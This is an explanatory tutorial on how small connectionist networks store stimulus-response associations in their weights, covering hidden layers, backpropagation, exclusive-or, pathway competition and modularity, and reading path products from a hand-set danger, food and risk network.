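# Reading stimulus-to-response pathways in the weights of a small trained neural network

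## How a small network stores responses to stimuli in its weights

A connectionist network, or artificial neural network, is a set of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. A stimulus enters as a list of numbers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes on one number, and the outputs of the final units give the response. Psychologists build such networks to model how a person or an animal learns to read a word, inflect a verb or run from a threat. The network learns its responses through training, which presents examples and adjusts the connection strengths a little at a time until the responses are right. Those strengths then hold everything the network has learned.

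A small network of this kind may have only twenty or thirty adjustable numbers, but a person looking at them will usually not see why the network escapes from danger or leaves food alone. Explaining this requires a *reading*, an account of which units and connections carry each stimulus to its response.

### Units, weights and layers

A typical small network has three layers of units: input, hidden and output. Input units take their values from the stimulus, and output units give the response. Connections run only forward, from input to hidden units and from hidden to output units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* compares input units to sensory neurons, output units to motor neurons and hidden units to all other neurons. This comparison is loose, and Flusberg and McClelland (2014), in *Connectionism and the Emergence of Mind*, prefer to treat a few units as a stand-in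 for the joint activity of a vast population of cells.

Each connection has a weight, which is a signed number. The receiving unit gets the sender's activity multiplied by the weight, and this product is the sender's *contribution*. A positive weight excites the receiver and a negative weight inhibits it. The receiver adds up the contributions and then adds its bias, a constant that is there whatever the stimulus. For a unit with three inputs the sum is

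z = w1 x1 + w2 x2 + w3 x3 + b

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, treat the bias as one more weight, on an extra input whose value is always 1. The same training procedure can then adjust both weights and biases. Because the extra input is constant, a bias can raise or lower a unit's activation regardless of the stimulus.

The unit applies an activation function f to z and sends the result, a = f(z). The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with 0. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any sum into the range from −1 to +1, and the older sigmoid maps it into the range from 0 to 1. *NN Review* (Whitney, 2026), a set of course slides based on Jurafsky and Martin's textbook of language processing, works through a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5 and inputs of 0.5,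 0.6 and 0.1. The sum is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87, and the sigmoid turns it into 0.70. A ReLU would send 0.87, and tanh would, by coincidence, also give 0.70. For a sum of −0.87, the sigmoid gives 0.30, the ReLU 0 and tanh −0.70.

Negative outputs can mislead anyone reading the weights. A ReLU unit outputs zero or a positive number, so the sign of its outgoing weight determines whether it excites or inhibits its target. A tanh unit can also output a negative number. When it does, a negative outgoing weight excites the target, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

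Since one equation per unit soon gets tedious, the usual notation collects the weights into a matrix, with a row for each receiving unit and a column for each sending unit. The whole network is then two lines:

h = f(W1 x + b1)

y = W2 h + b2

Here x is the stimulus, h the activities of the hidden units and y the values of the output units. W1 holds the weights from the input units to the hidden units, W2 holds those from the hidden units to the output units, and b1 and b2 are lists of biases. The output units have no activation function in this version, and the response is the output unit with the largest value. Computing h and then y is called a *forward pass*.

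### Knowledge in the connections

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that threshold units, which switch on when their input passes a fixed level, can compute "and", "or" and "not". In 1949, Donald Hebb proposed that changes at particular synapses, the junctions between neurons, might underlie learning. About a decade later, according to Thomas and McClelland in *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, Frank Rosenblatt developed a rule that could train the perceptron, a network with a single layer of adjustable weights. *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes that David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group published in 1986, turned this work into a movement in psychology.

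In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the opening chapter of the two volumes, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton describe networks that store connection strengths, which re-create a pattern when a suitable cue arrives. Most models of memory at the time instead treated knowledge as a stored copy of the pattern, and remembering as finding that copy and moving it into working memory.

Their illustration has four input units for the look of an object and four output units for its smell, with no hidden layer and with activities of +1 or −1. To link the look of a rose to its smell, they set each of the sixteen weights in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends, which makes every weight +0.25 or −0.25. They make a second set of sixteen weights the same way to link the look of a steak to its smell. Then they add the two sets, weight by weight, and the resulting network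 gives the right smell for both objects. This works because the two looks are uncorrelated, so each object's weights produce exactly zero when the input is the other object.

When the weights are added, eight of the sixteen cancel to 0 and the other eight come to +0.5 or −0.5. Each of those eight helps produce both the response to the rose and the response to the steak, so someone reading the combined network cannot sort them into rose weights and steak weights.

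Flusberg and McClelland write that a weight only determines how activity passes through it and does not stand for anything in the world, and that many associations can pass through the same weights. They also say that the knowledge in an ordinary computer program is open to inspection, while a network's is not. That seems too strong for a network of sixteen weights, since anyone can inspect sixteen numbers. But the numbers come without labels, which whoever reads the network has to supply.

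McClelland and colleagues also described, in the same volumes, a network that learned English past tenses from pairs of root and past forms. After training on enough verbs, it added *-ed* to verbs that weren't in its training data. It also went through a phase of errors like "camed", much as young children do. Nothing in the network corresponds to the instruction "add *-ed*". Researchers dispute how much such a model explains about children, but it shows that a rule can accurately describe what many weights do together without being stored as a separate item among them.

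### What a hidden layer adds

The rose-and-steak network manages without hidden units, and so do networks for many other tasks. The standard example of a task that cannot is exclusive-or: the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on, and off when both are on or neither is. *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation*, a chapter of a handbook for students of these models, proves it in four lines. Suppose a single output unit with threshold θ receives the two inputs directly, through weights w1 and w2. Then the four cases require

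- 0 < θ (neither input on, output off)
- w2 > θ (second input on, output on)
- w1 > θ (first input on, output on)
- w1 + w2 < θ (both inputs on, output off)

The first line makes θ positive. The second and third lines then make w1 + w2 greater than 2θ, and so greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth line. No learning rule can find weights that solve this task, because none exist. The four stimuli are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates the two "on" corners from the two "off" corners. A task for which such a line (or, with more inputs, a plane) exists is *linearly separable*, and a perceptron can perform only linearly separable tasks.

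A network with two inputs needs only one hidden unit to compute exclusive-or, where the output is on when exactly one input is on. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams set the weights of such a network by hand in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*. Each input connects to both the output unit and the hidden unit with weight +1. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are on. It connects to the output unit with weight −2, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. With one input on, the output unit receives 1 and turns on. With both on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off. The hidden unit acts as a third input to the output unit, which makes the task linearly separable.

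The activation function has to bend somewhere for this to work. If hidden units passed their sums on unchanged, the two lines of the general formula would collapse into one:

y = W2 (W1 x + b1) + b2 = (W2 W1) x + (W2 b1 + b2)

Without a non-linear step, a network with one hidden layer is equivalent to a network with no hidden layer whose weights are the product of the two matrices. Any computing power that a hidden layer adds therefore comes from the non-linear step.

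### Training by error correction

When Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published the perceptron's limits in 1969, they knew that hidden units could overcome them, but nobody had a dependable way to train hidden units. The *delta rule* is enough to train a network without them. After each example, it changes every weight by the learning rate (a small constant) times the output unit's error (its target minus its actual value) times the sending unit's activity. A hidden unit has no target from which to calculate an error, so backpropagation calculates an error signal for it from the output units' errors. It first runs a forward pass and compares the outputs with their targets. Each output unit's error signal is its error times the slope of its activation function at the current sum. To get a hidden unit's error signal, backpropagation multiplies each output unit's error signal by the weight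 leading to it from the hidden unit, adds up these products, and multiplies the total by the slope of the hidden unit's own activation function. Every weight then changes by the learning rate times the receiving unit's error signal times the sending unit's activity. Each step moves the weights downhill on the total squared error, and training repeats it over the whole set of examples, often hundreds or thousands of times.

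Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on exclusive-or, and it reached a solution after 558 sweeps through the four stimuli. Its hidden unit came on when neither input was on and then switched the output off, roughly the mirror image of the network they had set by hand. They ran the problem hundreds of times, and training got stuck only twice, both times in a version with two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output.

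Training has to begin from small random weights. If all the weights began equal, every hidden unit would receive the same error signal at every step, and the units would never differ. What each hidden unit ends up doing therefore depends partly on its starting weights, so the same unit may do different things in two networks trained on the same task.

### The example network

It helps to have one network whose every number is known. The one defined here is hand-set, with three inputs, two hidden units and three outputs, and it is a loose simplification of the alcohol-drinking network in Timme (2025), in *Reducing maladaptive behavior in neuropsychiatric disorders using network modification*, which has four cues, three hidden units and four actions. The inputs are danger (D), food (F) and risk (R), each 1 when present and 0 when absent. Risk means that eating would be unsafe, say because the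 food may be poisoned. The rest of the network is:

- H1 = ReLU(2D)
- H2 = ReLU(2F − 2R − 2D)
- Escape = 2 H1
- Eat = 2 H2
- Wait = 1

The network gives the response with the largest output. With the inputs in the order D, F, R, the rows of W1 are (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 2, −2), and b1 is (0, 0). The rows of W2 are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0), and b2 is (0, 0, 1). Ten of these seventeen numbers are zero.

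When danger is present alone, H1 receives 2 and outputs 2, which makes Escape 4. H2 receives −2, which its ReLU turns into 0, so Eat is 0. Wait is always 1, so Escape is the highest output and the network escapes. When food and risk are present together, H1 receives 0. H2 receives 2 from food and −2 from risk, which cancel. Escape and Eat are therefore both 0, and the network waits because Wait is the highest output. The table gives the four stimuli that later sections use most.

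| Stimulus | H1 | Sum into H2 | H2 | Escape | Eat | Wait | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Escape |
| Food | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Eat |
| Food with risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Wait |
| Danger with food | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Escape |

Three inputs allow eight stimuli in all. Of the other four, two lead to waiting (risk alone and no input) and two lead to escape (danger with risk, and all three inputs together).

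This network does not need its hidden layer, because the task is linearly separable, unlike exclusive-or. Direct connections giving Escape = 4D, Eat = 4F − 4R − 4D and Wait = 1 would produce the same response as the network to each of the eight stimuli. The hidden units are included so that there is something to read between stimulus and response.

The network's rule "eat if there is food and neither risk nor danger" depends on several weights and a bias. The weight from F to H2 is not enough by itself, because it also adds 2 to H2 when food comes with risk, and the network then waits. The rule also depends on the two negative weights into H2, the weight from H2 to Eat, and Wait's bias, which sets the level Eat has to beat. Raising that bias from 1 to 5, with the connection weights unchanged, would make the network wait whatever the stimulus, because no other output ever exceeds 4. The weight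 of −2 from D to H2 makes no difference when danger comes alone, since H2 would be at 0 anyway. It matters only when food is also present, because without it H2 would be at 2 and Eat would tie with Escape at 4.

No chain of non-zero weights connects any input to the Wait output, and its value is 1 for every stimulus. The network waits whenever Escape and Eat both stay below 1. Tracing connections back from Wait therefore cannot explain why the network waits in response to food with risk. The explanation is the cancellation at H2, which keeps Eat at 0.

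Trained networks can come to rely on the same kind of default. In their 1986 letter to *Nature*, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with six inputs and two hidden units to detect whether a string of 0s and 1s is symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible strings, the output unit had a bias of 6.4 and a weight of −8.8 from each hidden unit. When both hidden units are off, the output unit is on, which signals "symmetrical", and either hidden unit can switch it off. The weights into each hidden unit are equal in size and opposite in sign at matching positions on either side of the middle. The contributions from a symmetrical string therefore cancel to zero, as with food and risk, and the hidden units' negative biases keep them off. The weights' sizes are roughly 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2, a ratio of 1:2:4, so only a symmetrical string can cancel.

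### What weights hold and what activity shows

McClelland and colleagues distinguish a network's stored knowledge from its *active representation*, the pattern of activity across the units at a particular moment. In the example network, the seven non-zero numbers stay the same for every stimulus and, together with the rule for computing activity, determine the responses to all eight stimuli. The activities change with the stimulus. When food is present alone, H1 is at 0 and H2 is at 2. These values show which hidden unit is active for food, but not what the network would do if danger appeared.

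Different situations can also produce the same hidden activity. Food with risk, risk alone and no stimulus each leave both hidden units at 0, so a person who recorded only the hidden layer could not tell them apart. The weights show how they differ. In the first case food contributes 2 and risk contributes −2, in the second only risk contributes its −2, and in the third there is no contribution. However, the weights don't show which stimuli the network actually receives, so a large weight may belong to an input that is never active and therefore has no effect on behaviour.

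## When a hidden layer divides into separate pathways

The example network is easy to read partly because its two hidden units have separate roles. All activity that reaches Escape comes through H1, and all activity that reaches Eat comes through H2. A *pathway* is a chain of connections from an input through hidden units to an output, or a group of such chains that together serve one association. When a trained network has separate pathways, a person can read it one response at a time. A person could not read the rose-and-steak network this way, because every non-zero weight served both responses.

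Whether a layer counts as divided can depend on whether one looks at its units' activity or their weights. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) describes each hidden unit by a row of numbers, either its activity for every stimulus or its incoming and outgoing weights, and calls the layer modular if the rows fall into clusters. A unit has *mixed selectivity* if it responds to a combination of the things that vary in the task. H2 has mixed selectivity because it comes on for food only when risk and danger are absent, but its outgoing weights are not mixed, since only the one to Eat is non-zero.

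### Pathways that the designer builds in

In the Stroop task, people see a colour word printed in coloured ink and either read the word or name the ink's colour. Reading takes about 350 to 450 milliseconds and naming the colour about 550 to 650. A conflicting word, such as GREEN in red ink, slows naming by roughly 100 milliseconds, while the ink has almost no effect on reading. *On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990) explained this asymmetry with a small network that has one pathway for colours and one for words.

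The network's division into a colour pathway and a word pathway was fixed before training. Colour inputs connect only to the colour pathway's hidden units, and word inputs only to the word pathway's. Both sets of hidden units connect to the same outputs, "red" and "green". Two further units signal which task to perform. The hidden units have a bias of about −4, and the unit for the current task raises the net input of its own pathway's hidden units back to 0. A sigmoid is steepest at 0 and nearly flat at −4, so a stimulus has a large effect in the pathway for the current task and a small one in the other.

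Each training sweep included every word pattern but included each colour pattern with a probability of only 0.1, because people read words far more often than they name colours. The weights from input to hidden units started at +2 or −2. By the end, a typical excitatory weight was 2.63 in the word pathway and 2.20 in the colour pathway. Ten times the practice produced about three times the growth (0.63 against 0.20). Additional practice has less effect because backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the remaining error.

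This modest difference is enough to produce the asymmetry. When the task is to name the ink, a hidden unit in the word pathway receives a net input of 2.63 − 4 = −1.37 and outputs 0.20. When the task is to read, the matching unit in the colour pathway receives 2.20 − 4 = −1.80 and outputs 0.14. The word pathway also has larger weights from hidden units to outputs, so an irrelevant word affects the response more than an irrelevant colour does. In simulation, the network reproduced the slower colour naming, the interference from words and the near absence of interference from colours.

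In this model, the designers chose the two pathways and training set their strengths, so comparing the strengths in the weights would be informative, but finding two pathways there would not. A pathway's strength is also relative to that of the pathway it competes with. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment by MacLeod and Dunbar (1988), who taught people to use colour words as names for arbitrary shapes. After one day of practice, the ink colour interfered with naming the shape. After twenty days, the shape interfered with naming the ink colour.

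### The what-and-where networks

In the primate visual system, different cortical pathways process what an object is and where it is. Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, asked whether such a division has computational advantages. They trained networks to identify a shape and locate it at the same time. Some networks connected every hidden unit to every output, while others had separate groups of hidden units for identity and location.

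The researchers split the hidden layer themselves, though people sometimes cite this work as a case of pathways emerging in training. They found that the split helped only under some circumstances. When both groups had enough hidden units, the split networks formed more efficient internal representations.

Bullinaria (2001), in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, rebuilt the task and let the architecture evolve. The input is a five-by-five grid of cells. Each of nine shapes, made of five active cells, can appear in any of nine positions, giving 81 images. The network has 18 hidden units and 18 outputs, nine for "what" and nine for "where". Each network in a simulated population of 200 inherited its learning rates and how many hidden units served "what", "where" or both, then learned its weights by gradient descent. The better learners had more offspring.

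When training minimised squared error, the evolving population of networks moved from a fully shared hidden layer to an almost completely split one. The population trained to minimise cross-entropy, another common error measure, ended with a completely shared layer and learned clearly better.

Squared error and cross-entropy produce different error signals, which may partly explain why the choice between them matters so much. With squared error, backpropagation multiplies an output unit's error by the slope of its sigmoid. If the target is 1 and the output is 0.01, the error is 0.99 but the slope is only about 0.01, so the signal is also only about 0.01. Cross-entropy uses the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, which cancels the slope and leaves a signal of 0.99. Conflicts between tasks may do less harm when badly wrong outputs can recover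 this quickly, but the 2001 simulations do not isolate the cause.

The "what" and "where" tasks can conflict in a hidden unit's error signal, which is a sum over all the outputs the unit feeds. If more activity from the unit would reduce the error on the "what" outputs but increase it on the "where" outputs, the two contributions partly cancel, and the unit's incoming weights hardly change. Splitting the layer removes this conflict, but it also prevents a good learning procedure from finding a more efficient arrangement in which the tasks share units.

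Bullinaria repeated the simulations with 36 hidden units, because 18 is close to the minimum for the task. With cross-entropy, the populations again ended up with shared hidden units. With squared error, some populations split the hidden layer, some did not, and many contained both kinds of network. Changing the random seed could change the outcome. So squared error reliably leads to splitting only when hidden units are scarce.

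None of this shows that ordinary training divides a hidden layer by itself. Bullinaria reports in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems* that standard gradient descent tends to spread processing across the whole hidden layer, and that modules do not emerge spontaneously. Modules did appear in simulations by Bowers and Bullinaria in which connections grew between units, but only after the researchers added physical constraints by limiting the length of connections and placing the outputs for the two tasks far enough apart.

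### How pathways compete for one association

When several pathways could carry the same association, training determines how much each one contributes. In a linear network, where each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, we can calculate these contributions.

Take several pathways side by side, each a chain of L weights, with outputs that add up. The input is 1 and the target is s. Suppose that all the weights in a chain have the same positive value u, so that its *path product*, the weights along the chain multiplied together, is a = u^L. The remaining error is s minus the sum of all the path products. Gradient descent with very small steps changes each weight at a rate equal to this error times the product of the other weights in the chain:

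du/dt = u^(L−1) (s − sum of all a)

The chain rule gives da/dt = L u^(L−1) du/dt. Substituting the first equation and replacing u^(2L−2) with a^(2−2/L) gives

da/dt = L a^(2−2/L) (s − sum of all a)

The factor in brackets is the same for every pathway, so they all stop growing at the same time, when their sum reaches s. The target sets this sum, and the power of a determines how it is divided among the pathways.

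With one hidden layer, L is 2 and the power is 1. Each pathway then grows in proportion to its current size, and the ratio between any two of them never changes. If two path products start at 0.02 and 0.01 and s is 3, they end at 2 and 1. With two hidden layers, L is 3 and the power is 4/3, so the larger pathway grows faster even in proportion to its size. Dividing one pathway's equation by the other's and integrating shows that the difference

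a1^(−1/3) − a2^(−1/3)

stays constant during training. From the same starting values it is 3.68 − 4.64 = −0.96, and the only pair of positive numbers that has this difference and adds up to 3 is 2.78 and 0.22. For any L above 2, the power in the constant difference is 2/L − 1. The table gives the final path products for a target of 3 and four pairs of starting values, all in the ratio 2:1.

| Starting path products | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Three hidden layers |
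|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 and 0.001 | 2 and 1 | 2.95 and 0.05 | 2.99 and 0.01 |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 2 and 1 | 2.78 and 0.22 | 2.92 and 0.08 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 2 and 1 | 2.41 and 0.59 | 2.58 and 0.42 |
| 1.2 and 0.6 | 2 and 1 | 2.08 and 0.92 | 2.12 and 0.88 |

A single pathway is more likely to dominate when the network is deeper and when its starting weights are small. With more than one hidden layer, the gap between pathways widens as they grow. Pathways that start small must grow many times over to reach the target, so the gap has longer to widen than it does when they start near the target and soon stop growing.

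Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, analysed the general case, in which every layer of a pathway is a whole matrix of weights. They used singular value decomposition to break the mapping from inputs to outputs into independent features. Each feature links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs, and its strength serves as the target s for that feature. The pathways compete for each feature separately, so one pathway can win one feature and lose another. When the target is large, their equations give the same constant difference as the derivation above, with the same exponent, 2/L − 1.

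The researchers also trained networks with two pathways, each 1,000 units wide, to link eight objects to fifteen properties. Some properties belong to all the objects, some to half and some to only one. With one hidden layer, the two pathways shared each feature more or less evenly. With two or three hidden layers the shares were unequal, and with six, one pathway carried most of each strong feature. Which pathway did so for a given feature depended on the random starting weights. The same trend appeared with ReLU and tanh units.

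Concentration increases with the inequality between pathways, but not with the overall size of the starting weights. The table keeps the ratio between the pathways at 2:1, so it shows only the effect of size. Shi and colleagues' model seems to show the opposite, because larger random weights lead to more concentration there. But in that model they also make the pathways more unequal. The pathways in a very wide network start almost equal, and larger random differences give one of them more of a head start.

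A temporary deficit can have the same effect as an unequal start. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) uses the same kind of model to study early deprivation, with the two eyes as an example of two pathways. It reports that an early deficit in one pathway leaves the other with more of the feature, and that the effect grows with depth.

Shi and colleagues note that "pathway" is an arbitrary concept in a network with a single hidden layer, because every hidden unit connects to the same inputs and outputs and one could group the units in any way. Competition between linear pathways therefore gives no reason to expect that such a network, the kind psychologists use most often, will divide into separate pathways.

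The growth law also applies to networks that have direct connections from input to output, as some of the early exclusive-or networks did. For a direct connection, L is 1 and the factor in front of the error is 1 from the start, whereas for a path through one hidden layer with a product of 0.01, the factor is 0.02. The direct connection therefore grows fifty times as fast at first and will probably take over whatever part of the task it can perform, leaving the rest to the hidden units.

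### Large steps spread the work again

The derivation assumes very small learning steps. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that larger steps can reverse the outcome. The argument depends on *sharpness*, the greatest curvature of the error surface at a solution. Gradient descent can settle at a solution only if the sharpness is below 2 divided by the learning rate, because at a sharper solution each step overshoots and lands farther away than it started.

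For the pathways above, the sharpness at a solution is L times the sum of a^(2−2/L) over the pathways. With one hidden layer, this is 2s however s is divided among the pathways, so the learning rate does not affect which division is stable. With two hidden layers and a target of 3, the sharpness is about 13.0 if one pathway produces the whole output and 10.3 if two contribute equally. A learning rate between 0.154 and 0.194 therefore rules out the one-pathway solution but still allows the equal one.

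In Kim and Lee's simulations with these larger learning rates, one pathway pulls ahead at first, just as it does with small rates. Near the target, the error starts to alternate in sign, and these oscillations shift strength from the dominant pathway to the others until the solution is flat enough to be stable. They saw the same change in a tanh network with two pathways and two hidden layers, where a small learning rate produced one dominant pathway and a larger rate produced nearly equal pathways.

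(Anyone checking the algebra should know that Kim and Lee print the relative growth rate of two path products as their ratio to the power L − 1. That power is correct for the weights of a single layer. For the path products it is 2 − 2/L.)

Predicting how far a network's pathways will separate therefore requires knowing its learning rate and starting weights as well as its architecture and data. Published descriptions of small models don't always give both the learning rate and the starting weights.

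### Shared pathways learn faster but interfere

So far the pathways have competed for one association. Several associations can also share part of a pathway, and this speeds up learning. Suppose that K tasks receive the same input and each has target s. If every task has its own pathway, with a first weight c and a second weight b, then while the weights are small

dc/dt = s b and db/dt = s c

and both weights grow exponentially at rate s. If the tasks instead share c and keep only b to themselves, the shared weight receives an error signal from every task:

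dc/dt = K s b and db/dt = s c

When K tasks share their first weight, the growth rate becomes s times the square root of K, so four tasks learn twice as fast at the start as they would without sharing. If both shared and unshared pathways are available, the shared one grows faster and removes the error that would have made the others grow.

Andrew Saxe, Shagun Sodhani and Sam Lewallen developed a general theory of this race in 2022. It covers *gated deep linear networks*, in which gates switch whole pathways on or off for each stimulus and every active pathway is linear. According to a talk abstract on World Wide, a seminar listing site, learning in these networks reduces to a race with a built-in bias towards shared representations. This bias affects how well the network generalises and how well it transfers what it has learned to new tasks.

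Two tasks that share a hidden unit can interfere with each other when they run at once. For example, a linear hidden unit might receive one input from each task and send its activity to one output for each task, with all weights equal to 1. If only the first task is active and its input is +1, the first output correctly receives +1. If the second task is also active, with an input of −1, the hidden unit's inputs sum to 0 and both outputs receive 0. With a separate hidden unit for each task, the outputs would correctly receive +1 and −1.

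Cohen and colleagues argue that two active pathways interfere where they meet if they produce dissimilar patterns there, and help each other if the patterns are similar. In the Stroop model the pathways meet only at the outputs, so the interference is a competition between responses. A network avoids most of this interference if it performs one task at a time or has task units that reduce activity in the irrelevant pathway. Separate pathways are most useful when a network has to perform tasks at the same time.

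### Channels in ReLU networks

The linear results describe competition between parallel pathways that a designer built into the network. De Jong, Meigel and Rulands (2025), in *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks*, studied ordinary fully connected ReLU networks with several hidden layers. They measured each hidden unit's connectivity, or how strongly it connects to the rest of the network, by multiplying its share of the layer's incoming weight by its share of the layer's outgoing weight, ignoring signs. In the example network, H1 has a quarter of the incoming weight and half of the outgoing weight, so its connectivity is 0.125. H2's is 0.375.

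De Jong and colleagues used the rule for changing weights to derive an equation for how these connectivities change. When the initial weights are small and similar, all units in a layer start with nearly the same value, but this state is unstable because a unit slightly above the average grows and holds back the others in its layer. Weights in neighbouring layers also reinforce each other, so strongly connected units come to connect to other strongly connected units. The result is a *channel*, a band of strong connections from input to output.

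They tested the prediction on four data sets: artificial clusters, handwritten digits, white wine quality and California house prices. To find the channels, they removed every weight smaller than the average and counted the units they could still reach by tracing back from the output. Training markedly reduced this number. Later in training, the channel also began to alternate between wider and narrower from layer to layer.

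Channels did not form when the initial weights varied too widely, but some of those networks still reached high accuracy without them. Channels were also missing in poorly trained networks, those with an accuracy below 20 per cent.

A channel is different from a pathway for one association. The networks in these experiments had a single output unit, and one channel could carry everything the network had learned. High connectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for a particular response. In the example network, H2 has three times the connectivity of H1, but only H1 can make the network escape. A person reading a network with a channel can still start with a few strongly connected units.

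### When to expect separate, shared or mixed units

Non-linear units can specialise even in a network with one hidden layer. If a stimulus leaves a ReLU unit off, the unit's activity and slope are both 0, so backpropagation changes neither its incoming nor its outgoing weights for that stimulus. Units that come on for different stimuli therefore learn from different examples. This is the main reason not to apply the linear result for one hidden layer too strictly, and it makes the structure of the task important.

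*Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations Depends on Task Variable Range Independence* studies units whose activity cannot be negative and which keep their total activity low. It derives the conditions under which the best arrangement gives each task variable its own units. These conditions depend on whether the variables' ranges are independent, meaning roughly that one variable can take its extreme values whatever the values of the others. The eight stimuli of the example network include every combination of danger, food and risk. If danger never occurred with food, the ranges of these two variables would no longer be independent, and mixing them could become more efficient.

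That theory concerns the best arrangement, which training may not reach. *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (2024) examined tasks in which the context decides which response is right. Single units specialised only if the network started from a particular arrangement of its hidden activity. From other starts, the network either developed no structure or specialised only across the whole population of units, which a person looking at one unit at a time would miss. Networks with either kind of specialisation generalised quickly to new tasks, so a reader cannot tell from good performance which kind of hidden layer to expect.

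The theory in *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) also points towards mixing in ReLU networks. It explains how *structured mixed selectivity* emerges, where units respond to combinations of variables in an orderly way. In its equations, a pathway's learning depends on how its inputs correlate with the target, with one another, and with the inputs of other pathways that end in the same place. When a task treats its contexts symmetrically, all the pathways learn equally strong features, so none dominates.

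For a small network with one hidden layer and ordinary training, mixed units are therefore the safest guess. They become more likely if there are few hidden units relative to the features the task needs, because some units then have to serve several features (superposition). Sharing is likely when several responses depend on the same information about the stimulus, because the shared weights learn fastest. Separate pathways are reasonable to expect if the designer restricted the connections, or if the network has small initial weights, a low learning rate and several parallel pathways that each have more than one hidden layer. With a single hidden layer, separate pathways are most plausible when the responses depend on different inputs that vary independently and the units' activations cannot be negative.

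## Following pathways through the weights

The safest guess about an unexamined network is that its units are mixed, but anyone with a small network can examine its weights. The simplest method multiplies the weights along each path from input to output, then adds up the products for each input-output pair. This gives a table of how strongly each input raises or lowers each output, without any stimuli or recordings. The table is a good first look at a network, but for some networks it is badly wrong.

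### From weights to a table of path products

The first step is to put the example network's two weight matrices, W1 and W2, into one table. This one follows Ostojic and Fusi in giving each hidden unit a row, and adds a column for the biases:

| Hidden unit | From D | From F | From R | Bias | To Escape | To Eat | To Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| H2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

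Any chain from an input to an output now consists of two numbers in the same row. There are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 chains, and 14 of them include a weight of zero. The other four have these path products:

- D to H1 to Escape: 2 × 2 = 4
- D to H2 to Eat: −2 × 2 = −4
- F to H2 to Eat: 2 × 2 = 4
- R to H2 to Eat: −2 × 2 = −4

A path product is how much the output changes through that path when the input rises by 1, as long as the hidden unit is on. Two negative weights make a positive path product because the input inhibits a unit that inhibits the output. This has an effect only if something else, such as a positive bias, keeps that unit on.

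The last step is to add up the path products of all chains that share an input and an output. The matrix product W2 W1 contains all these sums, since computing each entry means multiplying each hidden unit's incoming weight by its outgoing weight and adding the results.

| Output | D | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Eat | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Danger drives escape, food drives eating, and danger and risk inhibit eating. These sums are also the weights of the direct connections that could replace the hidden layer.

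A list of the weights without their connections would not have shown this. If H1 fed Eat and H2 fed Escape, the network would contain the same seventeen numbers, but danger would make it eat. Path products are also more stable than single weights. If we double a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, every number in its row changes, but the path products and the network's responses stay the same.

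A network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and 5 outputs has 1,000 chains, so people usually list only the strong ones. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) generally picked out the largest weights in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They note that many small weights remain, and that they do not know how much these contribute to the network's behavior. Small weights can add up. For example, twenty-five chains with products of −0.05 together outweigh a single chain with a product of 1. In a small network, it is easy to check the effect of ignoring weights by setting them to zero, multiplying the matrices again, and seeing how much the table changes.

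### Where the sums go wrong

When risk is present alone, the table gives −4 for Eat, but the network gives 0 because H2 receives −2 and its ReLU turns this into 0. The same error occurs for all four of the eight stimuli that make H2's sum negative: danger, risk, danger with risk, and all three inputs together.

None of these errors changes a response here, because the network waits whether Eat is at 0 or −4. They would matter if something else also excited Eat. Suppose the network had a fourth input for a familiar feeder, with its own hidden unit and a path product of 3 to Eat. With the feeder and risk both present, the table gives Eat a value of 3 − 4 = −1, so the network should wait. But H2 stays at 0, so Eat reaches 3 and the network eats.

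The row for Wait contains only zeros because Wait's value comes from its bias, which the table leaves out. Treating each bias as a weight from a constant input adds a constant column, W2 b1 + b2, which is 0 for Escape, 0 for Eat and 1 for Wait.

Exclusive-or produces a worse failure, which the constant column does not fix. A ReLU network can compute it with two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

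y = h1 − 2 h2

The network comes from the textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. Cinar and Gaussier (2020) reproduce it in their course slides, *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*. Each input has a path product of 1 through h1 and −2 through h2, which add up to −1. Either input alone turns the output on, even though both inputs would inhibit it going by these sums.

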